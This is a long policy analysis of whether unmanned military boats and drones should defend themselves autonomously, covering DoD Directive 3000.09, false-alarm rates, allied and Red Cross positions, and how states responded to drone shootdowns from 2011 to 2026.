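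Other equipment is purely protective. General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9 Reaper, has tested a pod for it that warns of radars and missiles and releases flares and chaff to confuse them. By contrast, the version of the Sea Baby naval drone that Ukraine's security service presented in October 2025 has a stabilized gun turret that can recognize and track targets automatically. A person may still give the order to shoot, but software does more of the targeting beforehand.

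A defensive weapon can easily cost too much for the platform it protects. A modern Sidewinder costs several hundred thousand dollars, about as much as a small attack boat. The Pentagon plans to have its Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027, and Vincent reported that the command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange". A planner who takes that seriously may prefer to send three unarmed boats and accept losing one. The missile is cheap compared with a fighter jet it might destroy, but that comparison applies only in a war in which destroying the jet is a goal.

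### Why distance favors software

When an operator controls an unmanned boat through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometers up, the boat's video takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes another quarter of a second to return. Compressing the video and passing it through ground networks can push the total delay above a second.

Whether a satellite delay of one and a half seconds matters depends on the range. A shoulder-fired missile that averages 600 meters per second covers four kilometers in about seven seconds. The delay uses up a fifth of that time, and the operator needs most of the rest to notice the launch, understand it and react. But the delay is trivial against a missile fired from 30 nautical miles away, which takes almost a minute to arrive at a kilometer per second. The satellite link is therefore a weaker argument for autonomy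 than it first appears, since a crew on the spot would also struggle at close range. Crewed warships have carried automatic guns for decades for that reason.

Jamming is a better argument for letting unmanned platforms defend themselves without an operator. An attacker who jams the link cuts the operator off completely, and a boat that then stops defending itself isn't much use in a war. An article in War on the Rocks describes autonomous weapons as increasingly critical for US forces, which are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

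On a peacetime patrol the link may also fail because of a storm, a broken antenna or a mistake by the owner's own technicians. If the boat's gun switches to automatic operation when that happens, an equipment fault transfers the decision to kill from a person to software. Turning for home is a better default. The owner may lose a few boats, and an opponent gets an easy way to chase them off, but neither is likely to start a war.

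The same article objects to describing a human as "in the loop" because the phrase falsely suggests continuous tactical supervision, which even conventional weapons lack. It instead emphasizes the judgment of the people who authorize force before deployment. Relying on that judgment works well when the relevant facts are known in advance, as when a commander authorizes a boat to shoot down any missile that comes at it during the next three weeks. But the commander can't decide in advance whether a trawler that turns toward the boat during that time is lost, curious or hostile.

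### Intercepting, locating and judging

Shooting down an incoming missile requires less judgment than the other tasks that software might take over, because very little else at sea flies fast and straight at a target. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service around 1980, can detect, track and shoot at missiles without a person picking each one. The USS Stark had a Phalanx when Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987, but the crew had left the gun on standby.

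The difficulties are mostly mechanical. A Phalanx weighs several tons, far too much for a seven-meter boat, and a lighter gun may miss because the boat pitches in every wave. Some attack drones also fly as slowly as a light civilian plane, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Still, a mistake here usually wastes some ammunition or destroys somebody's drone, provided the software can reliably exclude aircraft with people aboard and nothing valuable is underneath.

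Locating whoever fired is harder. Radars have long traced artillery shells back to the gun, because a shell follows a predictable curve. A guided missile can turn in flight, so the end of its path is a less reliable guide to where it was launched. A radar that guides the missile reveals its own position, but the launcher may be some distance from it, and a heat-seeking missile needs no radar. Infrared sensors can detect the flash of a launch if it is in their field of view. Launchers on trucks and boats can also move after firing.

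Locating a launcher correctly also doesn't establish who fired it. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States couldn't prove to the court's satisfaction who had fired the missile that hit a tanker, even after years of collecting evidence. Software on a drone would have seconds to determine whether a launcher belonged to a navy, a militia or a third country, and then to check for civilians nearby.

Intent is even harder to judge, because the same behavior can have different meanings. A fast boat that heads for an unmanned vessel may carry explosives, a boarding party or civilians who want to film it. Under the US standing rules, no list of actions can define hostile intent in every case, yet a programmer has to write something close to such a list. Machine learning can find patterns in past approaches instead, but real attacks on unmanned boats are rare, so there are few examples to learn from.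 Some examples will also be mislabeled, because when a boat turns away after a warning, nobody may ever know whether it was about to attack. An opponent who learns which behavior triggers the gun can avoid that behavior during an attack, or use it to provoke a shot.

Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* opens with an episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis that illustrates the role of context. On October 27, 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine's officers had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, in heat that reached 45 degrees Celsius. They believed the Americans were trying to kill them and considered firing a nuclear torpedo in self-defense. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent because he thought the submarine was not under attack.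 A sensor on the hull would have recorded explosions close by, but Arkhipov had to consider what the Americans were trying to achieve with them.

This is only partly reassuring, since other officers on the same submarine were ready to make the wrong decision. A machine doesn't suffer from heat or fear. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Leys names as the main advocate of programming weapons to obey the law, has also argued that robots can be more cautious than soldiers because they don't have to protect themselves. When a target is uncertain, a robot can wait. But a rule that lets an unmanned platform use deadly force to protect itself gives up much of this advantage.

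An unmanned platform could be programmed to ignore intent and react only to acts, such as a missile launch or gunfire. This would remove the hardest judgment, but not all of the danger. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that wrote the Pentagon's original policy on autonomous weapons, has warned that even a robot that shoots only in self-defense might fire when people wished it hadn't (quoted in Leys). For example, a program that treats any gunfire as an attack would return fire after warning shots, which a person might recognize as a signal.

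### How often the alarm is right

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, here "hostile" and "harmless". If real attacks are rare, a classifier can be highly accurate overall and still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real system.

Suppose that 1 in 200 approaches to an unmanned patrol boat is hostile. The classifier catches 95% of the hostile approaches and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 20,000 approaches, 100 are hostile and 19,900 are harmless. The classifier raises 95 correct alarms and 398 false ones, so only 95 of its 493 alarms, or about 19%, are real. In the notation of probability:

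P(hostile | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.005) / (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995) ≈ 0.19

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If a quarter of approaches are hostile, as they might be off an enemy coast in wartime, the same software is right about 94% of the time.

| Out of 20,000 approaches | Peacetime patrol (1 in 200 hostile) | Wartime patrol (1 in 4 hostile) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile approaches | 100 | 5,000 |
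| Correct alarms | 95 | 4,750 |
| False alarms | 398 | 300 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 250 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 19% | 94% |

A navy that tested its software in a war, or in an exercise with many mock attacks, could therefore badly overestimate how well the software would perform on a quiet patrol.

A second check helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the vessel also has a camera whose software is as accurate as the first classifier but makes unrelated mistakes. If both must agree to raise an alarm, about 90 real attackers and 8 harmless boats remain, so 92% of the alarms are real. In practice, the mistakes are probably related. The radar and camera software can both mistake a fishing boat for an attacker because it speeds toward the vessel at night without lights.

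Even a 19% chance of an attack might justify force to protect a ship with a crew. If the boat's gun fired on every alarm in the peacetime example, it would shoot at about four harmless crews for each real attacker. If firing always stops an attack, the gun should fire only when the loss it would prevent is more than 4.2 times as bad as shooting at a harmless crew. A destroyer with 300 sailors might meet that condition when a single small boat approaches. An empty patrol boat wouldn't, unless the lives of a fishing crew were valued at far less than the boat.

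The owner of an uncrewed boat can also set the classifier to require much stronger evidence before it flags an attack. Suppose this setting catches only half of the attackers but wrongly flags just 1 in 10,000 harmless approaches. Out of 20,000 approaches, 100 of them attacks, it would give 50 correct alarms and about 2 false ones, so 96% of alarms would be real. The boat would be unprotected in the other 50 attacks. A navy might well accept that risk for boats it can replace, though no captain would accept it for a ship full of people.

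A human supervisor can in theory screen out false alarms. But with the original settings, four out of five alarms would be false, and a supervisor who keeps dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real one. Misidentification has also caused fatal accidents with trained people in charge, so adding a person helps only if that person has time and information that the software lacks.

### What Directive 3000.09 allows

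The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers how the military designs, buys, tests and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so a surveillance boat that steers itself across an ocean would come under the directive only if it were armed.

As the War on the Rocks article notes, the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

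Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

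Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review because an operator selects the targets. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (military equipment) are also exempt, which would cover many jammers. The exemptions extend to supervised autonomous weapons, such as the Phalanx, that protect crewed platforms or bases with people in them, if they engage materiel targets "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks".

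The 2023 edition of the directive added an exemption, absent from the 2012 edition, for supervised weapons that attack only materiel, if their purpose is "defending" unmanned vehicles or vessels on deployment. A flow chart in the directive shows that weapons that meet these conditions can go ahead under the ordinary acquisition rules. The Pentagon therefore already has a permissive policy on guns that defend unmanned boats.

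As written, the new exemption is also wider than the one for crewed platforms. It doesn't mention local defense, interception, or urgent or overwhelming attacks. It might therefore cover a supervised weapon on a drone that picked out and destroyed any radar that locked onto the drone, because a radar is equipment and destroying it could defend the drone. The drafters may have assumed that "defending" implied the same limits, but they stated those limits for crewed platforms.

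"Materiel" has a similar problem. The directive uses the definition in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, under which materiel includes items that equip and support military activities. Ships, aircraft and trucks fit that description even when people are in them. The 2012 edition excluded "selecting humans as targets", but on a literal reading of either edition, a program that selects a patrol boat is targeting the boat and not the sailors aboard.

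The following table applies the directive to an unmanned patrol boat.

| Defensive system on the boat | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| An operator picks the attacker, and the gun aims itself | No |
| Software picks incoming missiles and drones, and an operator can stop it | No |
| Software picks crewed attack boats, and an operator can stop it | Probably not on a literal reading |
| Software picks individual people who try to board | Yes |
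| Software jams radars on its own | No, if the effect is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| The gun is designed to keep picking targets after the link fails | Yes, because nobody can stop it |

A link failure is the case most likely to cause trouble. The directive defines a supervised weapon by an operator's ability to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and an operator who has lost contact with the boat can't do that. The 2012 edition required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they wouldn't select new targets on their own if communications failed. The 2023 edition leaves that requirement out. The change may matter less than it seems, since a weapon that could select new targets on its own would count as autonomous and lose the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. But designers now have to work out from the definitions what used to be a clear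 instruction.

The definitions also limit what an operator can approve in advance. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla. A general class of targets or a particular model of aircraft doesn't count as one. A drone is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon when its operator selects one battery's radar, but an autonomous one when the operator tells it to attack any fire-control radar that locks onto it during the next six hours.

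A weapon exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing, trained operators and a legal review. Acquisition officials must document why it qualifies for the exemption, and commanders may not use it outside the exempt categories without approval. Commanders must also follow the rules of engagement, which can forbid a boat's gun from firing even if the Pentagon has approved the gun for automatic defense.

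Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that advocates and experts found the new edition helpful because it clarified the process without major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both assessments can be right, since a flow chart makes it easier for engineers to tell whether a gun needs senior review, but if it doesn't, the officials best placed to think about escalation may never review the gun.

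Leys noticed a related omission in the 2012 edition, which hardly touched on the law about resorting to force. The 2023 edition requires compliance with the law of war and is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders didn't intend to target. That definition doesn't cover a gun that correctly identifies and sinks a boat it was set to sink, even if the sinking brings two countries close to war and the commander didn't intend that crisis.

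### The rewrite

The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest when President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. His memorandum set a deadline that fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement since then.

According to Small Wars Journal's summary, the memorandum requires the Pentagon to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. That requirement could support either a strict or a loose rule on self-defense. A gun that fires only when an officer approves clearly respects the chain of command, but a gun that fires by itself within limits the officer set a month earlier arguably does too.

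A week after the order, Arizona senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do about any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders will find it hard to check what the Pentagon does.

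Congress may set some of the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the existing review into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The testing office that would check these requirements faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

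Records would be especially useful for return fire by unmanned platforms, since there is no crew to explain why the boat's gun fired. A government that could show within hours what the software had detected would be better able to persuade an opponent that the shot was defensive, or to admit a mistake quickly. The duty to allow manual control is harder to meet when an opponent jams the control link. A boat's designers could satisfy it by making the gun stop firing when the link fails, but this would probably help an opponent with a good jammer, who could then disable the gun.

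The bill might also miss part of the problem if it looks at one weapon at a time. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat a whole "kill chain", the sensors, software and weapons that together find and attack a target, as a weapon system. Platform defense often works that way. The unmanned boat may detect the attacker, software on a server may classify it, and a ship over the horizon may fire, so a reviewer who inspected only the ship's missile would find nothing unusual.

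The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute was about whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its software, which Directive 3000.09 does not settle.

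### Other governments and the Red Cross

American allies describe the human role in different terms. Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulations, all with the same legal basis, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Britain's 2022 formula is "context-appropriate human involvement". It would allow close control over a gun that can hit people and looser control over one that shoots down missiles. That makes sense, but it leaves a great deal to whoever judges the context. In 2021, France's military ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted "partially autonomous" ones under human command. A supervised gun on an unmanned boat could fit either policy.

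China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but in a 2018 paper it defined them very narrowly. Among other conditions, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started, so the ban would not cover almost any defensive gun with an off switch. In the same paper, which Leys quotes, China argued that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold of war and make wars more frequent. That concern also applies to guns with an off switch. Russia has maintained that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control.

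Most governments don't say how these policies apply to the defense of an unmanned platform, which makes the policies harder to compare. The United States is unusual in having a written rule about it. The UN won't close this gap soon either. UNN's *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026) reported that a UN draft text no longer requires a person to verify a target before a strike.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, asked governments in 2021 to adopt stricter binding rules. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those that target people. It recommends restricting other autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and limiting their targets, how long they operate and how large an area they cover. It also says people should be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off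 in time.

An interceptor on an unmanned boat could meet these conditions fairly easily in open water. Its targets would be missiles and drones, its range would be short, and the navy could switch it on only when the boat entered a dangerous area. A gun that fired automatically at boarders would break the proposed ban on targeting people. For a weapon that fires at crewed boats, the Red Cross would first consider whether the target boat is a military object by its nature, as a warship is. Much of the harassment of unmanned vessels comes from small craft that could belong to a navy, a militia or a fisherman, and firing at one endangers the people aboard even if the software has selected only the boat as its target.

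## How states have responded when drones were shot down

Governments have lost many more drones than they have tried to defend, so most of the evidence on escalation concerns what happens after a loss. Owners have usually protested, and some have said nothing. Some shootdowns, however, have been followed by airstrikes. Israel bombed an air base in Syria in 2018 over an Iranian drone it had already shot down, and the United States bombed Iranian radar sites in May 2026 after losing a drone during a ceasefire.

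### The stealth drone that Iran kept

In early December 2011, Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy, unarmed American surveillance drone, and later showed it, almost undamaged, on television. NATO first said operators had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan. Iran said the aircraft had been about 225 kilometers inside its territory, and American officials soon told reporters that it had been on a CIA mission there. Apparently nobody fired at it. Iran credited its electronic warfare unit with taking over the controls, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

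Iran presented the capture as a defense of its airspace and complained to the UN Security Council. President Obama asked for the drone back. His officials had reportedly considered a mission to recover or destroy it, but feared that Iran would treat this as an act of war. Iran kept the drone, offered to send Obama a toy model instead, and later built copies.

CSIS researchers call the American response muted and suggest three possible reasons: the aircraft was largely classified, the mission was sensitive, or the loss didn't matter enough. The United States may have held back even if the aircraft had carried a crew. It also didn't retaliate with force when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and imprisoned its pilot, because it had no good answer to the complaint that its aircraft was deep inside another country.

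A state that loses an aircraft can more easily say little about it if no one was aboard. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) quotes the observation, from an analysis of Cold War drone flights, that a drone's name plate "doesn't receive the same public attention as an American pilot in prison".

### A drone and a jet on the Turkish border

In the autumn of 2015, Turkey shot down a drone and then a crewed Russian jet near its border with Syria, less than six weeks apart.

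The first shootdown was on October 16, when Turkish fighters destroyed a small surveillance drone about three kilometers inside Turkey. Turkey said its pilots had warned the drone three times before firing under their rules of engagement, although it isn't clear that anyone could have heard the warnings. American officials thought the drone was Russian, but Russia's defense ministry said all its aircraft in Syria had returned to base and its drones were working normally. Because Russia didn't claim the drone, it didn't have to say where the drone had been or respond to its loss, and it took no visible retaliatory measures.

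On November 24, a Turkish F-16 shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber. Turkey told the UN Security Council that the jet had ignored repeated warnings and spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace, while Russia said the jet had never left Syria. Both airmen ejected. Syrian rebels shot the pilot dead as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died trying to rescue the navigator.

Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, as Lin-Greenberg recounts. It also moved long-range air defense missiles to its Syrian base, banned many Turkish foods and stopped package tours to Turkey. It did not attack Turkey itself, and relations recovered after President Erdogan expressed regret the following June.

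Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, uses these two incidents to introduce remote-controlled restraint, his hypothesis that losing an unmanned platform provokes a milder response than losing a crewed one. They fit it well, but they also differed in other ways. Russia could disown a small drone, but not a bomber filmed falling in flames. The bomber was also worth far more. Rebels killed its pilot, which gave Russia a reason to bomb rebels regardless of any dispute over Turkish airspace. And by November Turkey had already shot down one aircraft without facing retaliation, so Russia may have concluded that it couldn't ignore a second.

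### The Iranian drone over Israel

On February 10, 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from T-4, an air base near Palmyra in Syria. Israel said the drone was armed and on its way to attack. Iran dismissed the claim, and Syria's allies said the drone had been on a routine flight against the Islamic State. Israeli officers said the drone was modeled on the American RQ-170 that Iran captured in 2011.

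Although destroying the drone had removed the immediate danger, Israel sent fighters to strike Iranian targets in Syria, including T-4. According to CSIS, Syria fired surface-to-air missiles at the eight Israeli jets as they returned, and one F-16 crashed in northern Israel after both crew members ejected. It was probably the first Israeli plane lost to enemy fire in decades. Israel then attacked twelve Syrian and Iranian targets, including air defenses and Syrian army bases, mostly around Damascus, and said it had hit eight of them. Russia, which had its own forces in Syria, complained that the Israeli attack had disrupted its operations.

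After shooting down the drone, Israel attacked the air base, while Iran did nothing visible about the loss of the drone itself. CSIS suggests that Israel attacked the base because losing a drone was not enough to deter Iran from flying another. If that is right, a cheap drone can make escalation more likely, because its owner loses so little that the other side may look for a more valuable target, such as an air base with people on it.

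The larger wave of Israeli strikes followed the loss of the F-16, whose crew survived. This again suggests that governments react more strongly to losing a crewed aircraft. But Syria would not have shot down the F-16 that morning if Israel had stopped after destroying the drone. The confrontation with Iran also resumed within weeks. In April, an air strike on T-4 that Russia, Syria and Iran attributed to Israel killed at least seven Iranians. In May, Iranian forces fired rockets at the Golan Heights, and Israel hit dozens of Iranian positions in Syria.

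### The Global Hawk

On June 20, 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a US Navy Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz with a surface-to-air missile. The Global Hawk is an unarmed surveillance drone, and this one cost $130 million. The US military said it was 34 kilometers from the nearest point of the Iranian coast, which would put it about 12 kilometers outside Iranian airspace. Iran published coordinates that placed the drone inside its airspace, said it had warned the drone away, and displayed wreckage that it said came from its own waters.

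President Trump approved strikes on several Iranian radar and missile sites and canceled them, by his own account, ten minutes before they were due. US Cyber Command went ahead with an operation against the computer systems that controlled Iranian missile launches. Iran's telecommunications minister said American cyberattacks had failed. Four days after the shootdown, the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's supreme leader and several Guards commanders.

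Trump made the lack of a crew part of his explanation. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, in remarks that Lin-Greenberg quotes, adding that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The Guards' aerospace commander drew the same distinction, saying that an American patrol plane with 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. Trump later said publicly that he appreciated this. Both governments had told each other that they considered an attack on an uncrewed aircraft less serious, whether or not Iran had really targeted the plane.

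Still, the United States came close to retaliating. Several of Trump's senior advisers favored the strikes, and he approved them knowing that the drone had no crew. He said he changed his mind because of an estimate that 150 Iranians would die. With a lower estimate, he might well have let the strikes go ahead.

In the next exchange, on July 18, the United States said that the assault ship USS Boxer had brought down an Iranian drone that came too close to it in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran denied losing a drone, so it had no loss to respond to.

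### The collision over the Black Sea

On March 14, 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea, southwest of Crimea. According to the United States, the drone was in international airspace. The jets dumped fuel on it and repeatedly flew in front of it before one hit its propeller, and the remote crew had to bring the drone down in the sea.

Russia said its fighters had not used weapons or touched the drone, and that the drone had maneuvered sharply and lost height. It also said the drone had flown with its transponder off into an area that Russia had closed because of the war in Ukraine. Two days later, the Pentagon released video that showed a jet dumping fuel as it came very close to the drone, and a damaged propeller blade afterward.

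The United States called the interception reckless and summoned the Russian ambassador, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin phoned his Russian counterpart. Austin said the United States would keep flying wherever international law allowed, but according to press reports, it moved its drone flights farther from Crimea. Russia decorated the pilots and sent ships to the crash site, although the drone's operators had wiped its software before it sank. That summer Russian fighters harassed American drones again, this time over Syria, where a flare from one jet damaged an MQ-9's propeller.

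No public evidence shows that the pilot meant to hit the drone, which made it easier for the United States to treat the collision as bad flying. The United States might have reacted in much the same way to a collision with a crewed aircraft if everyone aboard had survived. In September 2022, also over the Black Sea, a Russian fighter released a missile near a crewed British surveillance plane, which landed safely. Britain accepted Russia's explanation of a technical malfunction and resumed its flights with fighter escorts. Escorts cost money, but they protect the crew and allowed Britain to respond without shooting.

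### The MQ-1 and the strikes of May 2026

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on April 8, 2026, but it never completely stopped the shooting. Several military actions that followed were unrelated to the loss of a drone. The US Navy blockaded Iranian ports from April 13. US forces struck Iran on May 7, after Iranian attacks on three American destroyers, and again on May 25, targeting missile sites and suspected minelaying boats.

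At the end of May, Iran shot down a US MQ-1. The Air Force retired its MQ-1 Predators in 2018, so this was probably the Army's related Gray Eagle, a propeller-driven drone that can carry missiles. Iran justified the shootdown by saying the drone was over its territorial waters, which the United States disputed. Neither side appears to have published a flight track that would let outsiders decide.

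US fighters bombed radars and drone command sites at Goruk, on the Iranian coast, and on Qeshm Island in the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM said the strikes took place on May 30 and 31 in response to Iranian actions that included the shootdown. It described them as "measured and deliberate" and reported no American casualties.

That wording leaves room for other reasons, and CENTCOM also cited two one-way attack drones that threatened passing ships. The public statements don't make clear when the Guards shot down the MQ-1. The New Region's *CENTCOM strikes Iranian radar sites allegedly used for drones* (2026) reported that the Guards had announced an interception on Sunday. If they shot the drone down that day, Saturday's strikes can't have been a response to it, but if they shot it down earlier and announced it later, all of the strikes could have been.

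The United States might have attacked the Iranian radars on May 30 even if the MQ-1 had not been shot down, since it carried out a similar strike on June 5 without having lost an aircraft. US forces shot down four Iranian attack drones heading toward the strait that day and then hit coastal radars, again at Goruk and on Qeshm. CENTCOM called this a "defensive response" to protect shipping, according to Hilotin, in *US forces shoot down 4 Iranian drones, strike radar sites*. American commanders evidently considered the radars there worth attacking to protect ships.

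Iran's responses grew over the same days. After the May strikes, Iran reported another American attack, on a telecommunications tower at Sirik on its southern coast. The Guards warned that their response would be "completely different" if the aggression was repeated. After the June 5 strikes, the Guards said they had targeted two air bases in Kuwait and the US Fifth Fleet's remaining facilities in Bahrain, according to *IRGC pounds US bases in Kuwait, Bahrain after drone attacks* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

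Iran was therefore retaliating for bombs on its territory, regardless of whether the Americans had lost anything or anyone first. A government that bombs a radar because it lost a drone may see the two losses as roughly equal because both are machines, but the country with the radar may count only the bombing as an attack, particularly if it thinks it was entitled to shoot the drone down.

### The Apache and the strikes of June 2026

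On June 8, a US Army Apache attack helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its crew survived. Stewart, Gebeily and Ramadan (2026) reported in *US launches new strikes on Iran after helicopter downed* that Trump said Iran had shot it down. Other news reports more cautiously described a crash that the United States blamed on Iran. The public case for the US strikes therefore rested mainly on the American account.

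The strikes came on June 9. CENTCOM's *U.S. Completes Strikes in Response to Iran’s Attack on Apache* (2026) said that Air Force and Navy fighters had hit air defenses, ground control stations and surveillance radars near the strait. Like the May statement, it gave more than one reason, calling the attacks self-defense strikes and a "proportional response" to recent attacks on US forces and on commercial ships.

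This time Iran answered with attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, where it fired at an air base hosting US forces, according to Emirates 24|7's *US strikes Iran after helicopter loss, Iran attacks US air base* (2026). During the same operation, the Guards said they had destroyed an MQ-9 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Press TV's *IRGC downs MQ-9 near Strait of Hormuz as Iran responds* (2026). The United States doesn't seem to have announced a separate response to that loss, if it happened. Singling out one drone would have been hard amid an exchange of missiles and air strikes.

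The two sets of American strikes involved the same two governments and followed losses in the same area about a week apart. The main difference was that the May strikes followed the loss of a drone, while the June strikes followed the loss of a crewed helicopter. CENTCOM's accounts differ most clearly on who gave the order. It said that the June strikes took place "at the Commander in Chief's direction". In its May statement, it mentioned no such order and said only that fighters "swiftly responded", which suggests that commanders used authority they already had. But the president may have approved those strikes too, since a press release doesn't have to say so. He also had time to decide on the June strikes, which came the day after the helicopter went down.

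The difference in scale is harder to judge. In May, the United States named two places and reported destroying air defenses, one ground control station and two attack drones. In June, it reported strikes on several ground control stations, air defenses and radars, but gave their location only as near the strait. That suggests a larger operation, but CENTCOM didn't publish the number of targets or bombs in either case. The types of target were similar. The United States did not, for example, respond to the loss of the Apache by bombing Iranian leaders or oil terminals, although it had killed Iran's supreme leader at the start of the war.

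The president became involved after the crewed loss, and the strike that followed was apparently larger, even though nobody had died. This could reasonably be read as support for remote-controlled restraint, but the order of events could also explain the difference. By June 9, the United States had bombed the coast again and Iran said it had fired on American bases in two countries. In those circumstances, a second MQ-1 shot down on June 8 might have led to a presidential order too.

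The comparison is also weaker than it looks because the war was only suspended. US forces struck Iran at least five times between May 7 and June 9. One strike followed the loss of a drone and one the loss of a helicopter, while the others followed attacks on destroyers or threats to ships and US forces. A government that has been bombing another country for months already has aircraft in place and targets chosen, and it has less reason to fear starting a war. In peacetime, a president would have to start the bombing to retaliate for the loss of one surveillance drone, which Trump decided not to do in 2019.

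After the exchange of June 9 and 10, the two sides agreed on new ceasefire terms on June 12 and signed a memorandum on June 17. The agreement collapsed on July 8 amid attacks on shipping in the strait. Nobody has suggested that the Apache or the MQ-1 caused the agreement or its collapse, although the June fighting may have made both governments more eager to sign.

### Drone losses after the ceasefire

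Fighting continued on and off from July, and Iran kept announcing that it had shot down American drones. On September 8, its army claimed to have shot down an MQ-1 over the Strait of Hormuz, according to Press TV's *Iran shoots down US MQ-1 drone over Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Soon after, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran shoots down US military drone over Strait of Hormuz* reported an Iranian claim to have shot down a third American drone there. Press TV's *IRGC air defenses destroy another US MQ-1 drone over Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that on September 21 the Revolutionary Guards announced they had shot down another MQ-1.

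At least some of these claims were true. CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days*, published on September 17, reported that US officials, speaking anonymously, had confirmed the loss of at least two MQ-1s within a few days. Israel National News' *Iran downed at least two American drones in recent days* (2026) reported that CENTCOM refused to comment. CENTCOM had issued a press release in May about one MQ-1 and the strikes that followed, but in September it did not confirm the losses and apparently announced no strikes in response.

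The silence may have been deliberate. A government that announces a loss is likely to be asked how it will respond, so saying nothing makes it easier to let the matter drop. Lin-Greenberg expects leaders to find this easier with drones, since nobody has been killed or captured. But the events of September are weak evidence of restraint, because open fighting had already resumed. Losing a drone was by then an ordinary part of the war, and the United States could attack Iranian air defenses whenever it chose without linking the attack to a particular incident.

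The number of losses may also have made it impractical to respond to each one. On September 17, Iran claimed to have shot down its 53rd MQ-9 since the war began on February 28, according to Press TV's *Iran downs 53rd US MQ-9 drone since start of US-Israeli aggression* (2026). That would be nearly two a week, not counting MQ-1s. At roughly $30 million each, the MQ-9s would have cost about $1.6 billion. A country that answered every loss with an air strike would be bombing nearly twice a week, at times determined by when the enemy shot down its drones.

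Iran has good reason to exaggerate, and its claims sometimes conflict. On December 6, the Guards said they had used electronic warfare to take over an American MQM-170 south of Qeshm and land it intact. Later that day, the regular army said it had used electronic warfare to bring down an MQM-170 south of Qeshm, and that the drone had sunk. The Express Tribune's *Iranian army says it downed US drone near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported both claims. There may have been two drones, but it seems more likely that two rival services were claiming the same one. Either way, the success would be modest, because the MQM-170 is a small target drone built for gunnery practice.

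The army had also claimed to have shot down a reconnaissance drone the day before. Sputnik's *Iran Shoots Down US MQ‑9 Drone Over Strait of Hormuz* (2026), from Russian state media, reported that the army claimed to have shot down an MQ-9 over the eastern part of the strait in November. No American retaliation specifically for either loss is known. The United States was still using force nearby for other reasons. On December 6, a US aircraft disabled a tanker that the United States accused of trying to run the blockade.

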